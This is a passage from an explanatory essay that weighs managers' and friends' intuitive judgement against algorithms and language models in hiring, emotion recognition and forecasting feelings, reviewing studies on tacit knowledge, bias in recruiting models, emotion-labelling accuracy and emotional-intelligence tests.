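Relational and somatic knowledge are mainly a problem for programmers who need to state the rule in words. Collective knowledge is the most likely to limit the program as well, and Collins has long argued that it does. In 1990 he claimed that expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, can't contain knowledge embedded in social practice. In 2018 he made much the same argument about deep learning, although he granted that it recognises patterns well.

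### Learning without a rule

Suppose an employer has recordings of 500 past interviews and wants a program to learn from them.

1. Software turns each interview into numbers, such as the length of the pauses or how much the candidate's pitch varies.
2. The employer attaches a label to each interview. This could be the rating the manager gave at the time, or the person's performance two years later.
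3. The program starts with arbitrary weights, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get a prediction.
4. It compares the prediction with the label and adjusts every weight a little:

new weight = old weight + step size × (label − prediction) × cue

5. It repeats this over all the interviews until the errors stop shrinking, and the employer then tests it on interviews it hasn't seen.

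For example, if the program predicts a rating of 3 and the manager gave a 4, the error is 1. With a step size of .01, the program adds .02 to the weight of a cue that scored 2 in that interview. Large neural networks make the same kind of adjustment to billions of weights and also learn which features of the sound or text to use, all without the manager having to explain anything.

A program trained on a manager's ratings learns the manager's mistakes too. It can learn patterns the manager never noticed if it is trained on records of later job performance instead.

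This method has other limits besides a shortage of past cases. Some knowledge depends on a relationship. A colleague who has shared an office with candidate 5 for six years may know that she goes quiet when she is concentrating. A model trained on other people might classify her silence as boredom, and nobody has enough labelled recordings of her silences to train it on them. Practices also change, so a model trained on interviews held in offices may give wrong results for candidates on video calls, who look at the screen and not at the camera.

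### What a help desk's best agents knew

The best field evidence that a model can pass on unstated skill comes from a software company's help desk. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time diagnosing the problem.

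An AI company took a version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, and trained it further on the help desk's past chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The company also flagged chats by agents the employer considered top performers. Those agents knew when to ask another question before settling on a diagnosis and how to calm an angry customer, but nobody had to write these skills down as rules. The finished tool gave agents links to the employer's technical documents and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions.

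The employer couldn't train everyone to use the tool at once, so agents on the same team got access in different months. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the change in each agent's work with the change among colleagues who didn't have the tool yet. Access raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15%, or 0.30 from a starting average of 1.97. The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents and zero for the most skilled fifth. Agents with the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

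This is what we would expect if the other agents were learning the best agents' habits from the tool. Two other results support this explanation. After the tool arrived, the weaker agents' messages became more like the stronger agents'. And when outages stopped the tool's suggestions, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it arrived, so they had probably learned something from it.

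But some of the gain may have nothing to do with tacit knowledge. The tool linked agents to technical documents, where the knowledge was already written down, and improved their English. Managers also chose who got access when, which could distort the comparison. A small pilot is reassuring because the employer picked its users at random, and the 22 agents who got the tool improved about as much as those in the main comparison. However, the researchers couldn't identify the pilot's control group, so they compared those agents with other colleagues.

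The tool also depended on past examples, and it made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation. Agents gained most on moderately rare problems, which they seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data for the tool to learn from. The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. These agents also followed more suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if top agents stop coming up with their own answers, later versions of the model will have less to learn from when new problems appear.

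### Written criteria and learned judgement

An employer can now list the qualities it wants and ask a language model to score every interview against the list. If Polanyi is right, the list will leave something out. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such lists miss of people's judgements about creative and professional work. The researchers collected 2.8 million texts that people had judged, including stories that readers voted on, academic papers that reviewers accepted or rejected, and changes to computer code. For each of 42 tasks, they compared a model that saw only scores on stated criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud, with a model that also learned directly from the texts and people's verdicts.

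On one online forum for short stories, the stated criteria identified the more popular of two stories about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model trained on examples was right 79% of the time. Part of its lead came from irrelevant clues, and its accuracy fell towards 73% as the researchers removed them, still above that of the criteria. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, stated criteria recovered at least 85% of what the example-trained model could predict, compared with between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review.

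To check whether the model combining the criteria was too simple, Spangher and colleagues tried decision trees and other methods that let the weight of one criterion depend on another. None of them predicted better from the same criteria, so the criteria themselves seem to have missed part of what people valued.

The gap between what a trained model could predict and what could be predicted from the written criteria was wider in tasks where more people took part in each decision. This fits Collins's idea that communities hold knowledge that their members can't put into words. The evidence is fairly weak because it rests on a correlation of .46 across 28 tasks, and a crowd of voters differs from a prize committee in many other ways. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. If it is, the model must have picked up at least some tacit knowledge from examples.

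A language model can sometimes put an expert's unstated practice into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and worked with them to define three steps for replying to a child's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to describe the thinking behind the experts' replies. They then gave different guidance to groups of about 90 people with no experience of tutoring maths, and asked them to reply to new mistakes.

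GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were. Without guidance, the novices scored .84 points below the experts. The experts' own three steps reduced the gap to .43, and the steps GPT-4o extracted reduced it to about zero. Most of the difference was in the scores for caring. GPT-4o's first step was to acknowledge the child's effort, while the experts' version listed encouragement as one of ten strategies under a single step.

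This suggests that the experts left out something that showed in their replies. However, the scores came from a language model, which may simply have favoured replies that start with "Great job". Cho and colleagues also had experienced tutors score some of the replies, and their scores had a rank correlation of .71 with the model's, so the model's scores weren't arbitrary. Nobody measured whether the children learned more. In another test, GPT-4o wrote the replies, and general tips from a college web page led to overall scores about as good as those from the extracted steps, although the extracted steps produced more useful replies. So part of what looked like experts' hidden knowledge may have been ordinary good manners. With only one to three conversations, the method gave poor and unstable results, and an older, weaker model did worse with its own extracted steps than with the experts'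 three steps.

Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *AgentDS Technical Report*. They ran a ten-day competition in which 29 teams built predictive models for fields such as insurance and healthcare. They then tested AI systems working alone, which would have finished between 9th and 14th, above the middle of the field but clearly behind the best teams. Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential. However, the test put the AI systems at a disadvantage, because the researchers had created the data specifically to reward knowledge of each field, the AI coding tools got ten minutes per problem, and the human teams could use any AI they liked. The results therefore show that skilled people with AI beat AI alone at these tasks, but they provide little evidence about people working without AI.

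Collins still thinks some knowledge is out of reach for language models. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes a 2026 paper in which he and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversation in small, closed groups, which language models can't currently join. Managers also talk among themselves, for instance about which teams are falling apart. There is also an unsettled philosophical dispute about whether language models can have tacit knowledge. Budding argued in 2025 that they can, in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, who himself denied that neural networks could. We don't need to settle this to compare predictions. If managers' conversations help them predict who will do well, a model without access to those conversations will predict worse.

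### When experience produces skill

Suppose the manager does have a large store of unstated impressions. They might still be wrong. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and nurses whose intuition works. They expected to disagree when they compared notes in 2009. Instead Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that intuition is a form of recognition, and that it becomes reliable under two conditions:

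- The environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, even if nobody can name them.
- People have to be able to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them carefully about particular cases and made much of this knowledge explicit. Some of the signs the nurses were using had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers turned these signs into a course for new nurses.

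As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and after each interview he felt sure he knew how the person would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate. He called this the *illusion of validity*. He and Klein agree that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same to the person who has them.

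Experience can make someone's judgement worse if the feedback is misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such settings *wicked* learning environments, as opposed to *kind* ones, where feedback is quick and accurate. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected the people whose illness he predicted and became more confident with each new case.

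These conditions also explain why formulas usually beat human judgement. Kahneman and Klein think that people generally find strong, simple cues with enough practice and feedback. People do badly when the cues are weak, because weak cues are hard to notice and apply consistently, and a fitted formula can do both. Formulas also win when a task is so predictable that people make errors only through lapses of attention. Skilled people can do well at tasks between these extremes. This fits the results for weather forecasters, who get a clear answer every day, and for insurance managers, who wait a year for one when they judge salesmen.

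### The recruiter and the friend

Hiring is a bad place to develop intuition. The cues are weak, and the feedback comes months later, mixed up with the effects of a new boss or a bad quarter. A recruiter also never learns how rejected applicants would have done. Suppose she interviews 100 people and hires 20, and 14 of them work out. She'll remember a success rate of 70% and may put it down to her judgement. But if 56 of the 80 people she rejected would also have worked out, their rate is 70% too, and she would have done as well on average by choosing at random.

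Hiring can also be wicked in Hogarth's sense. If a recruiter tells a boss that a new employee is a star, the boss may give him the best projects and the most patient mentor. The employee then does well, partly because the recruiter predicted it. A review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, listed personnel selectors, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the occupations in which experienced people perform poorly. Livestock judges, test pilots and accountants were among those who performed well.

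Twenty years of hiring may therefore teach a recruiter a lot about some parts of the job and very little about others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*. She may be excellent at telling whether an applicant understands the work, since she can ask a follow-up question and find out at once. That doesn't make her particularly good at predicting how the applicant will perform two years later, though her confidence may easily carry over to that prediction.

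A close friend has much better conditions for learning to read your mood. The friend has heard your voice thousands of times, in good weeks and bad, so the cues are regular and specific to you. The feedback often comes within minutes, when you say that you slept badly or snap at a waiter. Kahneman and Klein use this as an everyday example of intuitive skill, since anyone can hear tension or tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone. They think a nurse recognises a sick baby in essentially the same way she notices that a friend looks tired.

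The friend's feedback has flaws too. People say "I'm fine" when they aren't, and a friend who believes them learns the wrong lesson. A friend also gets much better feedback about how you feel now than about how you'll feel in a year. But even before we look at how accurate people are at either task, these conditions give us a reason to trust the friend's reading of your mood more than the recruiter's prediction of your career.

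The manager who thought candidate 5 seemed flat falls somewhere in between. The manager has a lifetime of practice at reading faces and voices, but met her once, for an hour, when she was nervous and trying to make a good impression. The manager doesn't know how she normally sounds. After she is rejected, nobody will tell the manager whether she was bored, tired or just quiet.

### Two meanings of "unconscious bias"

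People who say that code can't capture unconscious bias usually mean leanings that improve an experienced person's judgement. Elsewhere, the term usually means prejudice. A manager might unconsciously mark down applicants who can't describe a past mistake, because such people have worked out badly before. The same manager might also mark down applicants with a regional accent, which might not predict performance. Both leanings feel like insight, so the manager can't tell them apart by introspection. Someone has to check whether applicants with the accent perform worse than those without it who have the same scores on everything else.

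Many plausible leanings might fail this test. *Decision Traces* (Bin Shafiq, 2026) examines the records of 10,765 sales agents hired by a large American insurer. Among those with a known outcome, 28.0% of agents with previous insurance experience reached the company's first sales target, compared with 33.7% of agents without it, even though a recruiter might well prefer applicants with that experience. None of the 3,597 résumé keywords common enough to test reliably predicted success.

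Bin Shafiq's company sells a competing way of scoring applicants, so it benefits from results that make keywords look useless. The data cover only people who were hired. Someone without insurance experience may have needed other strengths to get the job, which could make experience look harmful among the hires even if it helps among applicants generally. The study didn't record any manager's hunches, so it doesn't show that experienced managers were wrong, but it does show that a sensible-sounding preference can have little value when tested.

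Algorithms can pick up prejudice in the same way they pick up skill. Amazon trained an internal recruiting tool on historical data, and the tool reproduced the gender bias in those data, as Bin Shafiq notes, citing a 2018 report by the journalist Jeffrey Dastin. Suppose a manager has rated equal numbers of men and women, who are equally good on average, but has given women half a point less than men with the same test scores. A model fitted to those ratings will learn to subtract half a point for women, because that predicts the ratings best. This happens even though nobody wrote that rule and the manager may sincerely deny following it.

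Deleting the applicant's sex from the data removes only part of the problem. Suppose 40% of the women mention a women's college or society on their résumés and none of the men do. The model can no longer subtract half a point for being a woman, but it can reduce its errors by scoring résumés that mention such a college or society about .31 points lower than those that don't. On average, women would then score about .13 points lower than equally good men, a quarter of the original gap. Other clues, such as hobbies or gaps in employment, could restore more of the gap.

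A model of a manager's judgements is usually more accurate than the manager because it is more consistent, but it also applies the manager's prejudices more consistently. A manager who dislikes an accent may overlook it on a good day, whereas the model will penalise it every time. If several employers buy the same model, an applicant may face the same prejudice at all of them.

Training a model on outcomes is often better than training it on past hiring decisions. If women sell as much insurance as men, a model fitted to sales shouldn't mark them down, even if the managers who hired them did. This doesn't help if the outcome is itself a biased judgement, as a supervisor's rating may be. There are also preferences an employer shouldn't act on even if they predict performance, such as a preference for applicants without small children.

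Algorithms can also reduce prejudice. Kahneman and Klein say that loan decisions became fairer when lenders replaced loan officers' impressions with formulas based on objective data, because race and sex had less improper influence. Bin Shafiq cites research by Bo Cowgill which found that algorithmic screening can be less biased than human judgement. An algorithm may be more or less biased than the people it replaces, depending on its labels and inputs, so an employer has to test the system it plans to use.

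Language models need this test too, even if the employer never trains them on its own decisions, because they learn from text written by people with all sorts of prejudices. An employer can give the model the same résumé several hundred times, changing only the name, and see whether the scores change. The test is still necessary if the model has been told to ignore sex and race, because its scores may still depend on them. It's much harder to test a manager this way, since anyone would notice the repeated résumé.

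## Judging what someone feels

Suppose the manager writes "bored" next to candidate 5's name, and a program that analyses voices gives the same label. To find out whether the label is right, someone has to measure what she felt. Researchers can ask her, ask several observers what they think she felt, or record physical signs such as her heart rate.

### Three criteria that disagree

Bodily measures don't separate emotions very well, even though they look the most objective. A heart beats faster in fear, anger and excitement alike. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies and found no bodily pattern that reliably identified any one emotion. Much of the interpretation of these measures also depends on self-reports, since we know that a racing heart goes with fear largely because people have told us when they were afraid.

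Observers can agree with each other and still be wrong about what someone feels. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared people's labels for their own customer-service chat messages with those of three outside annotators. Some people reported annoyance in messages that annotators read as neutral, and others reported feeling neutral where annotators saw desire.

Self-reports have flaws too. People lie about their feelings, forget them or lack the words for them, and candidate 5 has a good reason to tell the manager that she's excited about the job. But when someone has nothing to gain by lying, their own report is usually the best evidence of what they felt, so it's the fairest standard for testing a manager's or a program's judgement of their feelings.

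### Learning how feelings look to others

Most emotion datasets contain observers' labels, because it's easier to pay strangers to label a thousand recordings than to find the speakers and ask them. A model trained on these labels learns how feelings look or sound to other people. If observers label quiet people as sad regardless of what they feel, the model will learn to do the same.

Suppose observers' average ratings of sadness correlate .3 with speakers' own reports. A model that reproduced those ratings perfectly would also correlate .3 with the reports. A more realistic model might correlate .6 with the observers' ratings. Its correlation with the reports would then be .6 × .3 = .18, unless it picked up something about the speakers' feelings that the observers missed, but its developer could still advertise the correlation of .6. Such a model might beat a single observer, whose ratings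 are noisier, but it would repeat any mistake that all the observers make.

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rated nine emotions in 450 remarks from therapy sessions. Its agreement with six human raters averaged .74, where 1 is perfect. That's good agreement with observers, but we can't tell from it how often the clients felt the emotions that the model and raters attributed to them. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that models can also differ systematically from observers, particularly on emotions that depend on what a writer implies.

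### Strangers' guesses about online posts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, used writers' own reports as the standard of accuracy. In the study, 123 American social media users uploaded 729 of their own posts from the past year. For each post, they ticked every emotion it expressed from a list of 27, or ticked "neutral".

Three annotators who shared the post's author's age group, gender and race then labelled each post, as did three who differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) labelled the same screenshots. A majority vote decided each group's labels.

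The researchers scored the labels with a measure called F1. Suppose authors ticked sadness for 10 posts and annotators ticked it for 8, and they agreed on 4 of them. The annotators' *precision* is 4/8 = .50, the share of their ticks that were right. Their *recall* is 4/10 = .40, the share of the authors' ticks that they found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × .50 × .40 / .90 = .44

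F1 is 0 if the annotators never match the authors and 1 if they always do. The table gives averages across the emotions.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of similar background | .38 | .29 | .32 |
| People of different background | .36 | .24 | .28 |
| Language models | .38 | .50 | .40 |

The models outperformed people only in recall. When they ticked an emotion, they were right about as often as people were, but they found half of the emotions that authors reported, while people found little more than a quarter. For at least half the posts, the majority vote of people from different backgrounds included none of the author's emotions. People of similar background did at least as well as the models on grief, sadness and curiosity.

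Low effort may explain some of the gap, since the annotators earned $2 for labelling 5 to 10 posts and may have ticked only the most obvious emotion in each. But that should have raised their precision, which was no higher than the models'.

Everyone did well when a post contained words like "happy" or "thank you", and badly when the text gave few signs of the feeling. One author introduced a pet dove by its name and breed and reported love, excitement and optimism. Others wrote posts full of emotional language but reported feeling neutral. The authors were judging what each post expressed, sometimes months after writing it, so their answers may not quite match what they felt at the time.

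These models are now old. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison with newer ones, using six models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, along with the emotions each writer had felt and how the writer had made sense of the event, such as who was to blame and whether anything could be done. Five strangers then read each of 500 accounts and guessed the same things. The stronger models matched or beat the strangers on some tasks but did less well at explaining what the event had meant to the writer, and all six had trouble identifying positive emotions.

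Sun and colleagues also replaced some writers' explanations with a stranger's contrary explanation, to see whether the models' emotion predictions would change to match. The models that predicted emotions best didn't always respond as expected. Some models may therefore associate certain situations with certain emotions without accounting for what the event meant to the writer.

Language models seem to judge a stranger's feelings from writing about as well as other strangers do, or somewhat better. A friend may do better than either. In 1992, the psychologists Linda Stinson and William Ickes found that male friends guessed each other's thoughts and feelings more accurately than male strangers did, mainly because they knew about events in each other's lives. This supports trusting a friend's reading of your mood, but it also suggests that the friend's advantage comes partly from information,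 some of which you could give to a program.

### A flat voice

Candidate 5's manager relied on how she sounded, not on anything she wrote. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested how well models predict speakers' own reports of *valence* (how pleasant a feeling is) and *activation* (how aroused or excited the speaker feels). Calling someone flat roughly means saying that their activation is low.

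Researchers trained models on podcast clips labelled by observers, then tested them on 273 natural monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. They measured agreement using the concordance correlation, which works like an ordinary correlation but also falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

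The audio model, WavLM, predicted observers' ratings of activation in the monologues fairly well (.48) but barely predicted the speakers' own ratings (.03). The speakers' ratings of valence were easier to predict. The best model, which used transcripts, reached .34, as did OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a language model with no special training for the task.

Human observers had the same difficulty. Their ratings of the monologues showed no positive agreement with the speakers' own ratings for activation (how aroused they felt), and agreement of about .30 to .35 for valence (how pleasant the feeling was). In these recordings, then, you could not have inferred how aroused someone felt from a person's or a computer's impression that they were flat.

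Acted conversations gave much better results, with WavLM reaching .53 for activation and .42 for valence. But people probably show more emotion when acting than when just talking. These speakers also rated themselves after watching the recordings, so they were partly judging themselves as an observer would.

Predictions of valence were much better when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B score each monologue for personal significance from 1 to 5. Its own predictions of valence reached .8 in the top group and .49 in the next, but were near zero in the bottom two. In the acted conversations, they reached .7 in the top group. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance scores by hand, and the model may have given high scores to speakers who simply stated their feelings clearly. If the result holds up, the manager would learn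 more by asking candidate 5 about something she cares about than by listening for energy in her voice.

### Why faces are weak evidence

The manager also saw candidate 5's face. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on whether people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face, whether they make it only when they feel that emotion, and whether the answers hold across cultures and situations. Facial expressions predicted emotions better than chance, but not well enough to identify an emotion with any confidence. Angry people, for instance, scowled only about 30% of the time, and people also scowl when they're concentrating or have a stomach ache.

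A scowl is weak evidence of anger. Suppose that 10% of candidates are angry, and that 30% of the angry candidates and 10% of the others scowl. Out of 1,000 candidates, 30 would be angry and scowling, and 90 would be scowling for some other reason. An interviewer or a program that took every scowl for anger would be wrong about three quarters of the scowling candidates, and would miss 70 of the 100 angry ones.

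Tests that use pictures of standard expressions avoid most of this problem, so high scores on them can be misleading. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave three models a 48-item test of recognising emotions from people's eyes. GPT-4o averaged 83%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40%, and a group of Italian master's students averaged 67%. The difference between GPT-4o and the students is too uncertain to show that GPT-4o is better at the task.

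### What emotional-intelligence tests measure

Language models do much better than people on written tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

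Two of the five tests cover what people typically feel in a situation, and the other three cover how best to handle one's own feelings or somebody else's. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels (presumably relief). Alfonso is fictional, and the test's designers took the right answer from a theory of emotion. This knowledge is useful, but it's about people in general. A real Alfonso might be sorry to see the supervisor go because he was counting on a reference.

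The human figure comes from earlier studies that validated the tests, mostly on students, and it depends a good deal on who took part. On the test that includes Alfonso, the 200 Australian undergraduates in Schlegel and colleagues' comparison averaged 60%. Williams and Rosman compared models with 118 psychology students in Sydney, who averaged 71% on the same test. GPT-4o still beat these students with 80%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro only matched their average. On another test, about white lies and bluffs, all three models got perfect marks, but the people they beat were children aged 12 or under.

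Models may also have seen published test questions during training. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) reduced this risk in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* by using a teamwork test whose unpublished answer key was based on the judgements of 109 experts. Scores could range from −24 to 24, and 276 people applying to become pilots averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, two other chatbots also beat the applicants, and ChatGPT and Gemini scored about the same as the applicants. So the models' high scores don't depend entirely on leaked answers. However, two chatbots sometimes chose an action as the best response in one run and the worst in another.

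Newer models still have particular trouble with emotions that a character hides. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, wrote 480 test items for nine models, including GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on hidden emotions, but got only 38% of these items right in English. GPT-5 got 32%, compared with 60% for emotions that characters showed openly. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and she asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that she felt hurt, but the answer key had her annoyed with him.

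A score of 38% is hard to judge without knowing how people would do on the same questions. The models did much better in Chinese, where GPT-5 got 58% of the hidden emotions right, so the language of the questions or the culture behind the answer key may explain part of the poor result in English.

### Forecasting feelings

The manager also wants to know how candidate 5 will feel about the job in a year. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have found that people are often bad at forecasting their own feelings. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), they and their colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be after getting tenure (a permanent post) or failing to get it. The academics expected failure to make them much less happy for several years, but those who had failed to get tenure in the past were about as happy as those who had succeeded.

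Gilbert and Wilson use the term *impact bias* for people's tendency to overestimate how strongly, and for how long, an event will affect them. People forget that other things will be going on in their lives, and they underestimate how good they are at explaining bad news away. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the questions researchers ask create some of the bias. Researchers often ask people how they'll feel about an event, then later ask how they feel in general, when they may not be thinking about the event. Gilbert and Wilson dispute this.

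People's forecasts of their feelings can have validity despite impact bias. If everyone expects to feel two points worse than they later do, every forecast is wrong, but the forecasts still rank people correctly by how they later feel.

The simple rule of expecting to feel as someone else did can be more accurate than imagining the experience. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him, and their predictions were more accurate. People expected the profile to help more. The dating experiment had only 25 participants, but a second one, in which 88 people predicted how they would feel about being evaluated by a peer, gave the same result. Candidate 5 might therefore do better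 to ask someone who already has the job than to imagine herself doing it.

Friends also have trouble predicting each other's reactions. In *Making Sense of Recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) recruited pairs of people who knew each other, such as friends and couples. Each person rated 12 jokes. Their partner saw four of those ratings and predicted the rest, and so did an algorithm that had learned from other people's ratings of the same jokes. The algorithm correctly picked which of two jokes the person preferred about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for friends and partners. Under Dunlap's conversion between correlations and pairwise accuracy, these rates correspond to validities of roughly .34 and .22.

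The friends had the same four ratings as the algorithm and also knew the person, so a lack of information about the person can't explain why their predictions were less accurate. The algorithm did have the advantage of data on how other people's ratings were correlated. Even so, neither was far above the 50% expected from guessing, and predicting whether someone will like a joke is easier than predicting how well they will do a job, because their ratings of other jokes help predict their rating of the next one.

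Some feelings may be hard to predict because they depend on a meeting that hasn't happened yet. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) had single people answer more than 100 questions about their traits and preferences before going on four-minute speed dates. Random forests trained on the answers predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in how much people tended to desire others, and 7% to 27% of the variation in how much others desired them. But the models couldn't predict which particular people would be especially attracted to each other. This shows a limit on what those questionnaires can predict, but the study didn't test human matchmakers, so it doesn't show that people would do better.

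### Do you need feelings to judge them?

A friend or a manager may have an advantage over any program in judging feelings, because they have been amused, bored and disappointed themselves. Meehl may have had something like this in mind when he described the therapist as an organism like the client. If a colleague has just lost out on a promotion, you can imagine how you would feel and guess that they are hurt, without any data on people who lost promotions. But this goes wrong when the colleague isn't like you, and there may be other ways to reach the right answer.

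Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, which is working out what someone feels, from *affective empathy*, which is sharing the feeling. The link between them is fairly weak even in people. In *It Takes Two*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008) filmed people talking about emotional events, then had others watch and judge how the speakers had felt from moment to moment. Viewers who said they tended to share other people's feelings were no more accurate overall, though they were more accurate with speakers who showed their emotions openly.

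In language models, the two kinds of empathy seem even further apart. GPT-4o had beaten psychology students at inferring what people feel. But when Williams and Rosman gave models a questionnaire about how much they share other people's feelings, GPT-4o scored 14, while a different group of psychology students averaged about 45. This score doesn't measure whether GPT-4o has feelings, because test-takers describe themselves, and a model's answers depend on how its developers trained it to do that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also warns that researchers have adapted such tests for models only superficially.

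We don't have to settle whether models feel anything to answer the objection. If they have no feelings, their results show that something without feelings can judge feelings about as well as a stranger can. If they do have feelings, they meet the requirement. Models did learn from text written by people who feel, as a defender of the manager could point out, and perhaps nobody could have built them in a world without feelings. But it doesn't follow that a model needs feelings of its own.

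A warm reply isn't good evidence of understanding either. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that people rated replies from three language models as more empathic than replies from people with a background in psychology. But most of the models' replies followed the same template of restating the problem, reassuring the person that their feelings made sense, and then giving advice or information. Conversely, in Chinese, GPT-5 had the second-highest score of Lv and colleagues' nine models on questions about recognising and reasoning about emotions, but came last in emotional conversations, partly because it offered solutions so quickly.

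People can also misjudge their own empathy. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found no relationship between how empathic people said they were by nature and how well they expressed empathy in conversation, although a language model scored the conversations. A manager who feels a strong connection with candidate 5 might therefore be no better than a colder colleague at telling whether she wants the job.

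### Cameras in an office

Employers often want to know how staff feel so they can tell who is about to leave. In *WELD* (2025), the computer scientist Xiao Sun describes a Chinese technology company that filmed consenting staff for 30 months with ceiling cameras in an open-plan office. Software classified the expressions of 49 people more than 730,000 times. EU law bans most emotion inference at work.

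Two trained raters agreed with the software on 88% of 1,000 images, but the staff never reported their own feelings, so nobody knows how often the readings were right. The software also overestimated anger. Its average probability for "angry" was .19, about four times the rate in standard image collections, and people with downturned mouths or thick eyebrows got the highest readings.

Sun first tried to forecast the group's average mood a day ahead. Assuming that each day would be like the day before gave better forecasts than four more complicated models.

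Predicting who would leave seemed to go better. Of the 27 people with at least 30 days of readings, 14 left during the study. An early attempt was almost perfect, but only because it used readings from the days just before people left. With readings from only the first 30 days, the best model had an AUC of .79, compared with .50 for guessing. This means that 79% of the time, the model rated a random person who left as a higher risk than a random person who stayed.

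The AUC treats leaving as a yes-or-no outcome and ignores how long the cameras had been recording each person. For example, the company upgraded its software in the summer of 2023, so people who first appeared after that would have had slightly different readings and less time to leave. A model could use those readings to tell leavers from stayers without detecting anything about their feelings. Sun thinks differences in how long people had been at the company inflated the result in this general way.

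A survival analysis deals with this by predicting when people leave and comparing each leaver only with people who were still there at that point. Its concordance index is the share of these pairs in which the person who left first had the higher predicted risk of leaving. Guessing would score .50, and predictions based on faces scored .52.

Both figures are imprecise because the sample was so small. The 95% interval for the AUC runs from about .61 to .96. The survival analysis also used a different model and fewer facial measures, which may explain some of the drop. But a manager who wants to persuade someone to stay needs to know who is likely to leave soon, and the readings barely helped predict that.

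## Predicting how well someone will do a job

A company knows for certain whether someone has left, but how well they did the job is usually a matter of opinion, most often their supervisor's. Before we ask whether a manager or an algorithm would better predict candidate 5's performance, we need to know how well supervisors' ratings measure performance.

### What a supervisor's rating measures

Two supervisors who rate the same employees agree only moderately. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites reviews that found average correlations of .52 and .60 between two supervisors' ratings. One review found a correlation of .60 for simple jobs and .48 for complex ones, which probably include middle management.

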